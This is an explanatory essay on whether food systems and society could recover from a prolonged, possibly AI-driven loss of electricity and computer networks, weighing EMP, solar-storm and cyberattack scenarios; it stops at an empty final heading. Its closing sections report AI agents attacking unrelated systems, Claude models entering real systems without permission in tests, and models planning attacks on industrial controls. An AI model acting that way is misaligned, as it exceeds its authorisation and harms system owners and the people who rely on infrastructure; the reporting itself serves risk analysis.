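# Could agriculture and society recover from a prolonged loss of digital and electrical infrastructure?

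## What would be lost, and how food depends on electricity

Farms, mills, shops and waterworks across most of the world run on electricity, and increasingly on computer networks that also need it. If both failed over much of the world for months or years, people would face a food crisis. Researchers who ask whether society could recover from such a loss have mostly considered nuclear war and solar storms, but artificial intelligence now raises the same question. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that companies are building AI into the core of US infrastructure faster than they can guard against the risks. A fault in an AI system could therefore stop an essential service, and AI also helps people who want to stop one on purpose.

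The attacks so far have done little damage. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts to probe programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and switches, in sectors that include energy, water and food production. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported that around the same time intruders altered the water pressure in some US towns, and a British power plant shut for four days after a break-in that The Telegraph attributed to Iranian-backed hackers. The rest of Britain's electricity supply continued as normal. AI models are more capable than this limited damage suggests. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, and three of them produced complete plans in about 90% of attempts, as Sabin (2026) reported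 in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Three others that the testers ranked at the frontier did so in only 18% to 32% of attempts. The models received information about their targets and only had to plan the attacks, so the test doesn't show how many of the plans would have worked.

### Three kinds of loss

How long a blackout lasts depends first on what has broken. In a *software loss*, a fault or an attack disables the computers that control the grid (the connected system of power stations, transmission lines and substations that supplies a region), but the turbines, lines and transformers still work. This happened in Ukraine in December 2015, when malware hit three utilities and cut off hundreds of thousands of homes. The outage lasted six hours, according to the insurer Allianz (2026). *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of what makes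 countries resilient to global catastrophes, notes that Ukraine has been able to return its grid to manual control after Russian attacks on the digital parts, but that operators of more modern grids are less likely to have that option. The same attack could therefore take far longer to undo in a richer country. Recovery can also be slow even when the equipment is sound. If the whole grid has gone down, engineers need a black start, which is a restart from power stations that need no outside electricity, and working communications to coordinate it.

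*Physical damage* takes longer to repair. Large power transformers, which change voltage between parts of the transmission grid, are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to make, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). The factories that make them also need electricity. Most of the literature on physical damage concerns solar storms and electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy from high-altitude nuclear explosions), because either can wreck transformers over a wide area. Software can also break machinery by driving it outside its safe limits, and the NSA lists equipment damage among the possible results of the attacks it described. It is much less certain that attackers could destroy hundreds of transformers this way.

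Both cases assume that the cause has stopped by the time repairs begin. In a *continuing attack*, crews have to restore systems that attackers, human or software, are still trying to disable. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that this threat should be taken seriously because a software agent can copy itself and doesn't need the fuel, ammunition and spare parts that a drone or robot would soon run out of after escaping human control. In 2025 they found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they judged the last stage of an attack, deciding what to do once inside, to be the hardest to automate. Such an agent would still need powered computers and a connection to its target, and a blackout removes many of both. It could not reach equipment that staff can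 operate by hand, and Dubber and Lazar include analogue backups among their proposed remedies. Recovery would be slower, however, because operators who dare not reconnect a grid to its computers must run it with many more people.

### Regional and worldwide loss

The size of the affected area matters as much as the kind of damage, because almost every past recovery has relied on outside help. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes two examples. A power and water outage in Japan's Chiba Prefecture took about two weeks to repair, and in that time more than half of the affected households could not cook, wash or communicate as usual. On one island, crews had restored less than 20% of the electricity after a month. In both cases, the rest of the world still had power and could send food, fuel, generators and repair crews.

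Researchers use the term *global catastrophic infrastructure loss* when that outside world is missing or too small to help. Jehn and colleagues define it as a disruption of infrastructure and industrial production on a continental to global scale, most likely through a long electrical grid failure. Moersdorf and colleagues give four possible causes: high-altitude nuclear explosions, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks on many grids, and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work in critical industries. An AI-driven attack would count as a cyberattack, though it might have no human coordinator.

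No event of this size has ever happened, and a bad regional failure would not automatically grow into one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that spare capacity, emergency institutions, skilled staff and alternative suppliers normally contain a disturbance. It spreads only if the links between systems carry the damage onward and these barriers also fail. Food trade could spread the damage without any further blackout. World trade in food and fertiliser is concentrated in a few major countries, as Moersdorf and colleagues note, so a loss confined to one of them could affect farms and households elsewhere that still had electricity.

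### From power to plate

Nearly every step in getting food to a city kitchen depends on electricity. Factories use the Haber–Bosch process to make ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen in the air and hydrogen, which usually comes from natural gas. Ammonia production takes about 1% of the world's energy use, according to *Wheat in 2025*, a review of wheat farming. Electric pumps move diesel from refineries through pipelines and depots into tractors, and other pumps lift water onto fields. Fans keep the air breathable in poultry and pig sheds. After the harvest, food depends on grain dryers, mills, cold stores, lorries and electronic tills, and households need tap water and a working stove to cook it. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models this chain as five linked systems: the grid, liquid fuels, the internet,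 transport and the people who do the work.

The first losses would be animals kept in sheds. Joshua Pearce, a professor at Western University in Canada, writes in Økologisk Nu's *Here are eight ways we can feed ourselves* (2026) that automatic feeders and drinkers would stop, and that in hot weather poultry and pigs would begin to die within hours of the fans stopping. Some German farms without working backup power have already lost all their animals within hours of a power cut, because the weather kept farmers from moving them outside.

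Chilled food is nearly as fragile. About 70% of the US food supply is refrigerated at some point, according to Modern Farmer's *Is Your Refrigerator Running?* (2014). Meat, fish and dairy products are unsafe after about two hours without refrigeration, but a closed cold store stays cold for a good while after the power fails, so the two hours begin only when the food warms up. Card payments need power at the shop, at the bank and in the network between them, so an outage can stop a fully stocked shop from selling its food. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, opens with a scenario in which Americans lose electricity, phones, bank withdrawals and the means to buy food or petrol all at once. City water lasts somewhat longer because gravity keeps it flowing until the tanks and towers are empty, after which it needs pumps.

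Within days, the loss of electricity would disrupt supplies of fuel and food. Pumps at depots and filling stations are electric, and Pearce expects tractors, harvesters and irrigation generators to stop within days to weeks, depending on how much fuel each farmer has stored. Some fuel would remain in underground tanks, where people could extract it with a hand pump or a small generator. People would also rush to buy fuel and food. When criminals disrupted a single company, Colonial Pipeline, in May 2021, the US East Coast had panic buying and fuel shortages. Shops have little spare stock to meet such a rush. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a study of the economics of extreme risks, describes an economy of small inventories, just-in-time deliveries and long supply chains. Fresh fruit and vegetables often keep for only a day or two at room temperature.

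Over the following weeks, lorries run out of fuel, and edible grain sits in silos far from the people who need it. Mills stop, but people can still boil whole wheat or maize if they have fuel and water. A grain farmer who loses diesel at planting or harvest may lose the year's crop, while losing it in midwinter does little immediate harm. How long cities could hold out depends on how much food and fuel is in stock.

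The loss of fertiliser would take the longest to affect food supplies, because crops already in the ground when the power fails have often received much of what they need. The shortage would appear at later harvests and would be very large. Synthetic nitrogen supports just under half of the world's food supply, according to *Self-fertilizing crops*, a 2025 article on plant biotechnology, which puts yearly use at about 115 million tons. *Breeding progress of nitrogen use efficiency of cereal crops* reports that half of all synthetic nitrogen goes to maize, rice and wheat. Those three crops and soybean provide 57% of the calories and 61% of the protein that people eat, according to Moersdorf and colleagues. *Wheat in 2025* reports that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, an increase due mainly to nitrogen fertiliser.

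These figures measure how much of today's food supply depends on fertiliser, but they do not forecast how much would be lost. Crops take up only about 35% of the nitrogen that farmers apply, so careful rationing could make a smaller supply of fertiliser go further. People could also eat the large amounts of maize and soybean now fed to farm animals and fish.

The need for irrigation is also seasonal. By a widely used estimate, irrigated land makes up about 20% of the world's cultivated area and produces about 40% of the world's food. Without electricity, gravity-fed canals would still water some of this land, and diesel pumps would water another part until the fuel ran out. Crops that depend on electrically pumped wells could fail in the first dry season.

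Jehn and colleagues expect regions that use little fertiliser and pesticide, including many smallholder areas, to keep producing about as much food as they do now. The people most exposed live in cities, which depend on constant food deliveries from elsewhere, and in countries whose farms depend most on industry.

### What German farmers have in reserve

Kuntke, Linsner and colleagues are among the few researchers who have asked farmers how long they could keep going. For their paper *Resilience in Agriculture* (2022), they held 12 group interviews in 2019 with 52 people who own or lead agricultural businesses in south-western Germany. They then surveyed 118 people online from across the country, nearly all of them farmers.

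About 42% of survey respondents had no generator, although many interview participants said that the law obliges cattle and pig farms to keep an emergency generator and fuel for it. In the survey, 57.6% said they could operate for less than 24 hours without electricity, and only 14.4% said a week or longer. More respondents chose less than 24 hours than lacked a generator, so at least some owners did not expect theirs to keep the farm going. The fuel for these generators would last between a few days and a week on average. Even after a short power cut, one dairy farm with milking robots needed two days of work to get the system running properly again.

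Communications were weaker still. None of the farmers had stand-alone radio equipment to use if the phone and internet networks failed. Nearly half (46.6%) described their farm's technology as quite or very dependent on the internet, and 36% of those who used farm management software expected it not to work offline at all. Nobody in the groups named dependence on the grid or the internet as a risk of going digital before the interviewers raised the subject. The farmers could still carry data on a USB stick and, as long as they had fuel, drive to the contractor's home to talk.

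The sample is small and was recruited partly through a farmers' mailing list, and respondents were guessing about a situation most of them had never faced. Kuntke and colleagues conclude that an outage of more than a few days would realistically cause complete harvest failures and kill animals. The animal deaths are well documented, but the harvest failures are not, and Kuntke and colleagues themselves describe crop farming as rather independent of electricity. Wheat needs diesel at a few points in the year, while a pig shed needs power every hour. The longest answer in the survey was "one week or longer", so it can't be used to determine what would happen after three months.

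### Three views of the outcome

Some expect most people to die of hunger, thirst and disease, which would overwhelm cities long before anyone could restore power. Others think a lasting worldwide loss is unlikely. They point out that past attacks have cut power only briefly, and they doubt that natural events would cause long outages. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, for example, cites work by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, as questioning whether solar storms would cause very long outages. A third group accepts that industry might stop but thinks farming without it could still feed everyone. Cole et al. (2016), in *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled*, calculate that non-industrial methods could feed the world's population several times over.

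Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how long the electricity would stay off. When Blouin and colleagues modelled a cyberattack on the US grid, with recovery in weeks or months, food consumption fell substantially but there were still enough calories for everyone. When they modelled an electromagnetic pulse over most of the continental United States, with recovery taking a year, the result could be famine. The outcome therefore depends first on the length of the outage, and then on whether stocks of food and fuel would last until a harvest. If they did, the size of that harvest would depend on how far yields fall without industrial inputs, and on whether animals, hand labour and wood could replace diesel engines. The milder result also assumes that people share food equitably, so rationing, public order and the survival of governments would affect whether everyone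 could eat. Food supply would also affect how soon industry could restart, since the people rebuilding it would need to eat.

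## The view that most people would die

The best-known warnings that most people would die come from American work on electromagnetic pulses (EMP). Congress set up a commission on the subject, usually called the EMP Commission, which published its main reports in 2004, 2008 and 2017. William Graham, an engineer and physicist, chaired it, and Peter Vincent Pry, who worked on its staff, kept repeating its warnings to Congress and the press. Both focused on a nuclear explosion high above the United States, but most of their argument is about what happens after the electricity fails, so it also applies to other causes. At a July 2008 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), Graham named a widespread, well-coordinated cyberattack as another possible cause of catastrophe.

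### From a blackout to mass death

The argument begins with how essential services depend on each other. The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) describes what a telephone exchange would need in a long blackout. Once its batteries ran down, it would need a generator, and the generator would need fuel that someone had to pump, deliver and be able to sell. The technicians who repair the exchange would need transport, food and water, and the engineers restarting the grid would need working communications. Graham gave Congress an example from the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. A large exchange in Manhattan had four hours of battery power, and the phone company planned to bring in a portable generator. But the traffic lights were out and the streets were gridlocked, so the generator didn't arrive in time and the exchange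 went down.

Repairs would be slow for similar reasons. Utilities employ enough people for routine maintenance and borrow crews from other regions after a storm, but after a national failure those crews would be busy at home. Because of automation, few people know how to run the equipment by hand, and emergency generators generally have less than 72 hours of fuel. A long enough blackout could exhaust the workers, fuel and spare parts needed to end it. The commission sponsored a simple simulation in which the grid and the communications network each needed the other to recover. Recovery took much longer than if either could recover independently. The commission's earlier *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (Foster, Gjelde and colleagues, 2004) warned that outages could reinforce each other until they had "irreversible effects on the country's ability to support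 its population".

Food would run short during the repairs. At the hearing, Graham agreed that an average city has about three days' supply. The EMP Commission gave a larger reserve in its 2008 report, which said that supermarkets hold one to three days of food and that the regional warehouses that restock them hold about a month's supply for several counties, though much of the warehouse food would spoil without refrigeration. People with no food become virtually incapacitated after two weeks and typically die after one or two months. Without water they die in three or four days, so many would drink from rivers and ponds as untreated sewage flowed into them. Backup generators could not keep the largest waterworks running, because some use about 100 megawatts.

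The last step concerns how many people the country could feed without industry. In 1900, 39% of Americans lived on farms, but by 2008 fewer than 2% did. Over the same period the population grew from about 76 million to 300 million, while the amount of cultivated land grew by only 6%. The commission credited machines, fertilisers, pesticides and high-yield crops with making this possible. According to this argument, if all these stopped working, the land could support only about as many people as it did before industry, and the rest would die. The commission made a similar comparison in its 2017 report, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*. The United States had fewer than 60 million people in the 1800s, the commissioners wrote, and they had "many skills and assets necessary for survival without today's infrastructure". They wrote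 that a long blackout today could kill "a large fraction of the American people".

### Where the 90% figure came from

People who hold this view often estimate that 90% would die within a year. Pry (2014) told a House subcommittee that a nuclear pulse or a solar storm could kill "9 of 10 Americans through starvation, disease, and societal collapse". The Blaze (2016) attributed the 90% estimate to the commission, but the preface and food chapter of the commission's 2008 report warn of deaths on a large scale without giving such a percentage. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, an article sympathetic to the commission, says its three reports found that "millions" could die.

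The 90% figure does appear in the record of the 2008 hearing, where Roscoe Bartlett, the congressman who had led the effort to create the commission, took it from a novel. He said he had read a prepublication copy of William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which attackers launch a missile from a ship and explode a nuclear weapon about 300 miles above Nebraska. A year later, 90% of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are still alive in New York City. Even in the hills of North Carolina, where the story is set, 80% have died.

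Bartlett asked Graham whether this was realistic. "We think that is in the correct range," Graham replied. He added that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country with 300 million people, most of whom don't provide their own food. As a rough justification, he said that ten per cent of the population would be 30 million people, which was "probably the range where we could survive as a basically rural economy".

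The novel came out in 2009, according to Task & Purpose. AllSides' *Author* (2025) reports Forstchen telling an interviewer that 90% of Americans would die within a year, based on an estimate by the commission. The novelist was therefore citing the commission for a number that its chairman had endorsed after hearing it from the novel. Bartlett has also warned that a large solar storm could kill 80% of Americans, Inside Defense reported. According to NewsBusters, a partisan site that criticised the magazine's article, *Popular Mechanics* objected that the 90% claim came directly from science fiction. The objection is fair about the number's history, but Graham gave his own reason for believing the number.

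His answer was not based on a model. The EMP Commission acknowledged in 2008 that no available simulation could adequately handle simultaneous failures in several interdependent systems, and it described its own simulation of the grid and communications as illustrative. A broader simulation, of a pulse off the Californian coast, left out the physical damage that would slow recovery, and it covered services and economic output, not deaths. The possible famine in Blouin and colleagues' later model supports the general argument, but even a very severe famine can kill far fewer than nine people in ten.

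### Whether past population sets a limit

The case for 90% therefore rests mostly on Graham's comparison with a rural economy, and the result depends on the year chosen. If the country could support only the 76 million people it had in 1900, about 75% of the 2008 population would die. If it could support the 60 million mentioned in the 2017 report, about 80% would die. A figure of 90% requires a comparison with around 1860, when the country had about 30 million people.

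A more basic problem is that a country's past population isn't the most people its land could have fed. The American population was growing quickly in both 1860 and 1900, so food supply was not capping it at those levels. Farmers today would also still have some of the better crop varieties bred since then.

But the country's fields might at first feed fewer people than they did in 1900. About 30 million people lived on farms then, and many had the animals, tools and skills to work without electricity or diesel. By 2008 only about 4.5 million people lived on farms, and few of the others could have taken over the work without training. The shortfall might last at least until enough people had learned to farm and had the equipment they needed.

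Even a very low limit on harvests would not by itself kill most people within a year, because they could also eat stored food. The 2008 report puts private grain stocks in the United States at more than 255 million tonnes. That is about 850 kilograms per American at the time, more than a person would normally eat in a year. Stocks vary with the season, and much of the grain is far from the cities. Most Americans would starve in the first year only if a large part of this grain went uneaten because people could not move it, prepare it or agree on how to share it.

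### What recorded power cuts show

Short power cuts already kill people, and the size of the effect gives a rough check on the claim. Ai, Crago and Mullins (2025), in *Heat, Power Outages and Mortality in the United States*, compared outages with monthly death rates in US counties from 2015 to 2019. They found that each additional hour without power went with a 0.04% rise in a county's monthly death rate. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so a full month without power would give:

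720 × 0.04% = 28.8%

That is about 29% more deaths than usual, or about 33% if the hourly increases compound.

A 29% rise in the death rate is far smaller than the death of 29% of the population. About 2.8 million Americans died each year during the study period, a little under 0.9% of the population. A 29% increase lasting a whole year would add about 800,000 deaths, or roughly 0.25% of the population. The 90% claim implies about 290 million deaths, more than 350 times as many. The annual death rate would have to rise about a hundredfold.

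However, this calculation is too weak to refute the claim, because it applies an average effect from mostly short outages as if hour 700 did no more harm than hour 7. Ai and colleagues found larger effects in longer and more widespread outages, so the true figure for a month would probably be higher. Each hour of outage in a month also increased the harm from a hot day by 3%. PreventionWeb's *How blackouts during heat waves amplify mortality and morbidity risk* describes a simulation of three large US cities in which a blackout lasting several days more than doubled the estimated rate of heat deaths during a heat wave. The simulated share of people needing medical attention ranged from 3% in Atlanta to more than 50% in Phoenix.

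The biggest difference is that the outages in the data never led to famine. Lorries kept delivering food from places that had power, and hospitals could send for fuel or move their patients. Even in Puerto Rico, where many people had no electricity for months after Hurricane Maria in 2017, ships and aircraft could bring supplies. A death rate measured under those conditions can't show what would happen once food deliveries stopped. Deaths might rise modestly for several weeks and then climb steeply when households ran out of food.

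The commission's own examples support this point. Hurricane Lili blacked out coastal Louisiana in 2002 and closed 30 supermarkets, but nobody died of hunger or thirst, because neighbouring areas could supply such a small region. Hurricane Andrew hit Florida harder in 1992, and two weeks later food was still not reaching many victims, despite help from distant states. When Hurricane Katrina cut off food and water in New Orleans in 2005, most people left. In a nationwide blackout, people leaving a city might find no electricity or spare food anywhere they could reach.

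### Which deaths could reach 90%

The loss of medical care would kill some people almost immediately, starting with those on electrical life support. Others would die as local stocks of medicines ran out. Very many people could die this way, but the number could not come close to 90% of the population, because most people can survive a year without hospital treatment or regular medication.

In most cities, disease from contaminated water would be a greater danger than thirst, which would kill quickly only where people could not reach any water at all. The EMP Commission noted that people could boil water over open fires or treat it with iodine tablets or a few drops of household bleach. Disease would kill a large part of the population only if these methods failed on a huge scale because people lacked firewood, chemicals or information. Hunger would add to the deaths, since malnourished people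 are more likely to die of infections.

Most of the deaths would therefore have to come from hunger or the diseases that accompany it. That could happen within a year only if several things went wrong together. The electricity would have to stay off almost everywhere for months, because even a partial recovery could power some trains, mills and waterworks. Engineers disagree about whether a pulse could do that much damage, and the nuclear policy expert Jeffrey Lewis told Connecticut Public (2017) that the effect is real but gives no reason to expect a "Hunger Games scenario". Stored grain would also have to remain out of most people's reach, and the next harvest would have to fail or not reach the people who needed it.

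The argument also requires help from abroad to be too small or too late. That is hard to assume in the case the commission studied, where most other countries would still have electricity and ships. It is much easier to assume in a global disaster, so parts of the argument are stronger for that case than for the national disaster Graham had in mind. But the 90% figure does not apply to the whole world, because it is based on a comparison with American history, and smallholder regions would lose much less of their harvest.

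The commissioners thought mass starvation might be avoidable, even in the United States. They recommended that the government plan to protect and ration food in regional warehouses, and to process and deliver grain from private and public stores. Those plans would need fuel, vehicles and working communications, which would be among the first things lost in a long blackout.

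## The view that a worldwide, lasting loss is unlikely

Mass starvation would require a long, nearly universal blackout, and many grid engineers and industrial security specialists doubt that any attack could cause one. They accept that intruders can get into a utility's computers and black out a city, since both have happened, but they doubt that anyone could black out several continents at once and then stop engineers from restoring power.

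### Why a blackout is hard to sustain

The world has many separate power grids. The eastern United States, the western United States and Texas each have their own, and so do Britain, continental Europe and India. Generators on different grids are not synchronised, so a collapse spreads less easily between grids than within one. Within each grid, utilities have bought equipment from different makers over several decades and set it up site by site, so an attacker trying to disable several grids would have to repeat much of the work for each one. Jehn and colleagues list decentralisation among the features that most often make countries resilient, because it leaves fewer single points whose failure would be catastrophic.

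Attacks on industrial equipment have usually required specialised knowledge and months of expensive planning, according to the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026). The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme in 2009. Its makers spent years on it and built a physical replica of the Iranian centrifuge systems to test it. Much of that effort would have been useless against a different plant.

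Grids also have protective relays, devices that measure current and voltage and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the readings become dangerous. A large blackout often happens because many relays open breakers one after another. Customers lose power, but the generators and transformers survive, and engineers can restart them. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and most had it back within about two days.

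Relays are an imperfect defence against software attacks because many modern ones are small computers. In a 2007 test, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only computer commands. But that was one machine at a test site, and an attacker would have to repeat this at hundreds of working power stations and substations to cause a shortage that lasted for months.

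An attacker also loses the advantage of surprise after the first outage. Operators can disconnect their equipment from outside networks and send staff to work the switches by hand. William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse University, told Newsweek that a successful attack on part of the American grid would leave customers without power for "days or weeks" (Skinner, 2026, *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*). His estimate is for an attack on only part of one country's grid, when the rest of the country could send help.

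### Two attacks in Ukraine

The best evidence for this view comes from Ukraine. In December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three utilities, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Technicians ended the six-hour outage by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Because the attack also damaged control computers, the utilities were still running their grids with limited automatic control two months later.

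In December 2016 attackers struck a single transmission substation outside Kyiv with malware that automated more of the work. The city lost about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of its demand at that time of night. Staff again restored the supply by hand, this time in little more than an hour.

The second attack could have been worse. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring power might damage the substation. This failed. The outage was therefore short partly because of the attackers' mistakes, which might not recur in better software.

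Even so, attackers with a strong motive and years of access to Ukrainian networks never caused a long blackout with software. Since 2022 Russia has done far more lasting damage to Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones, which suggests it found software less effective. But both cyberattacks were small enough for the available technicians to visit every affected site. A utility with hundreds of substations out of action would take longer to restore power.

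### The 2019 study of electromagnetic pulse

Engineers have also questioned the months-long blackout that the EMP Commission expected from a nuclear explosion high above the United States. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that utilities fund, began a three-year study of the subject in April 2016 with 63 American utilities. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, describes its methods and results. The study treated the pulse as three parts, which engineers call E1, E2 and E3:

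| Part | Duration | Strength | Effect that EPRI expected on the transmission grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Rises in 2.5 billionths of a second | Up to 50,000 volts per metre | Damage to some relays and other electronics |
| E2 | A millionth to a hundredth of a second | About 100 volts per metre | None |
| E3 | One second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | Possible regional collapse, little damage to transformers |

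For E1, EPRI used a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory with a peak of 25,000 volts per metre, and also considered a more severe peak of 50,000. Its engineers exposed equipment directly to the field at a laboratory in Charlotte and sent surges through the equipment's wiring at another in Knoxville. They also measured how well real substation buildings block the field, and found that a building with metal on all six sides protected the relays adequately. The equipment withstood the field itself better than expected, but was more vulnerable to surges through its wiring. The simulated surges were larger than expected, and the equipment failed at lower voltages than expected.

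According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI estimated that E1 would disrupt or damage relays at about 5% of line terminals, where transmission lines enter substations, and at 15% for the more severe pulse. Neither level of damage would necessarily bring down the grid. But EPRI was unsure how a damaged relay would behave, and the effect on the grid depends heavily on whether the relay opens its breaker or leaves the line unprotected.

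E3 is the part of the pulse that could destroy large power transformers, because it drives slow currents through long transmission lines and overheats the transformers at their ends. EPRI modelled explosions over 11 hypothetical targets, with a field of 35 volts per kilometre. It found that voltage could collapse across a region but that widespread transformer damage was unlikely. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* says the research did not support the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years.

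EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, provided that utilities had first protected their equipment against E1. It gave no such assurance for a grid without that protection. It also said little about power stations, where a pulse might damage the controls of generators needed for a restart.

Critics focused on this gap. In 2019 nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry specialists met at a summit on electromagnetic defence and began a review of the study. The resulting essay, *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), objected that EPRI had left out both power stations and the local distribution lines that serve customers. Horton, who led the EPRI study, agreed that it covered only transmission and told EPRI Journal that he didn't want people to conclude "that EPRI has solved the HEMP problem" (HEMP is a high-altitude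 electromagnetic pulse). That August, a task force at the grid standards body NERC reached a similar judgement in its *EMP Task Force DRAFT Strategic Recommendations* (2019), which called for more conclusive testing and noted that a pulse could affect distribution lines, control systems and perhaps customers' own appliances.

EPRI later reassessed the transformers, adding a possible future threat of 50 volts per kilometre and using 89 models of how they heat up. It assumed that the grid would keep running during the pulse. This is the worst case for the transformers, because a grid collapse would disconnect them and let them cool, which can protect equipment needed to restore power. EPRI has also worked with utilities on pilot projects to protect substations, and in a later paper on these projects it repeats that more protection is needed.

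The study is evidence that an American blackout of many months is less likely than the EMP Commission believed, but it does not rule one out. The case against a worldwide blackout from electromagnetic pulses is stronger. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) estimates that a global effect would probably take hundreds of nuclear detonations. A war on that scale would kill huge numbers of people in other ways. None of this work establishes what a cyberattack could do, because malicious commands can reach equipment that a pulse would leave unharmed.

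### Whether AI changes the scale

The engineers' case depends partly on how much time and skill an attack requires, and AI could reduce both. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought such a swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that later swarms could do more if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

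Amodei's main evidence was an incident in which agents from OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same disregard for their instructions could cause a catastrophe.

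*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that several security specialists rejected the forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it is made up of many different networks and technologies. The engineers made much the same point about grids. An official at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, added that a swarm needs costly computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet runs almost free on hijacked machines. If the swarm used a commercial model, the company running that model could also notice and cut off its access. Moreover, the Hugging Face agents were taking part in a hacking test with their safety filters turned off.

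Others told Sabin that a swarm could do great harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers. The security researcher Emerson Brooking told Newsweek that AI lets more people find and exploit weaknesses, "potentially against hundreds of targets at once". The Frenos test of AI attack planning gives Brooking's claim some support, because an attacker who can automate the planning can plan attacks on several grids instead of one.

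A made-up example shows how much depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose that disabling any one of five grids for months has a one-in-ten chance of success, and that success against one makes success against the others no likelier. The chance of disabling all five is then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

Suppose attackers have a one-in-100,000 chance of disabling five grids that share no flaw. If all five instead rely on the same flawed software, and attackers have a one-in-100 chance of using the flaw to disable them all, the risk is about a thousand times higher. Nobody knows the real numbers. The dispute is largely about which case is closer to the truth, and how far AI agents could adapt an attack to each grid without a shared flaw.

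Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, takes a position between Amodei and the sceptics. He told Wilson that the popular picture of the danger is exaggerated, but that most people still underestimate it. Lee thinks AI leaders' worst-case scenarios distract from the help that AI already gives to criminals and states. He believes defenders could win but doesn't expect them to. Lee wrote in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that attackers are already inside industrial networks, and that state-backed groups are mapping how the controls operate the machinery. His company sells protection against such attacks, but his account fits the history of Stuxnet, where most of the work came before the attack.

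So far, criminals seem to have automated little of this. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. It found that AI had not run any of the attacks by itself, though some attackers may have used AI tools.

At least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, according to Skinner's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (The Cipher Brief, 2026). Microsoft's office software went down partly because of a bug that dated from July, and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide after a surge of network traffic destabilised old equipment. The failures briefly made fears of a larger loss seem more plausible, but Skinner reports that officials saw no evidence that they were connected or malicious.

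AI may still have contributed. Wilson reports that US officials blamed a rush to update software, at a time when AI was finding bugs faster than organisations could safely fix them. Separate systems could therefore fail in the same week without an attacker, because their owners were all rushing repairs. A single bad update can also reach every continent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many by hand. Most of the computers were working again within about a week, and the world's power grids kept running.

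The clearest evidence that AI models will enter real systems without permission comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models did so during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model that was deliberately given internet access also took unauthorised actions online. All these models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public versions.

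Anthropic blamed its own operational security, but it also found fault with the models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says the models showed motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This weakens one possible reassurance, that an AI system would attack infrastructure only if a person told it to. But none of the four cases involved a blackout, and getting into a computer is only the first step towards controlling a substation.

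These events fall far short of a global catastrophic infrastructure loss. Attackers have entered industrial networks and cut power to part of a country for a few hours, and AI models have broken into real systems on their own. No confirmed cyberattack has kept a national grid down for a day, and none has caused lasting damage to grids on several continents. This record is only partly reassuring, because the most capable attackers may be holding back. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry malware in 2017, told Wilson that he suspects leading states are stockpiling their best methods, so outsiders "don't really see what they have, only what they use".

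### Shutting networks down on purpose

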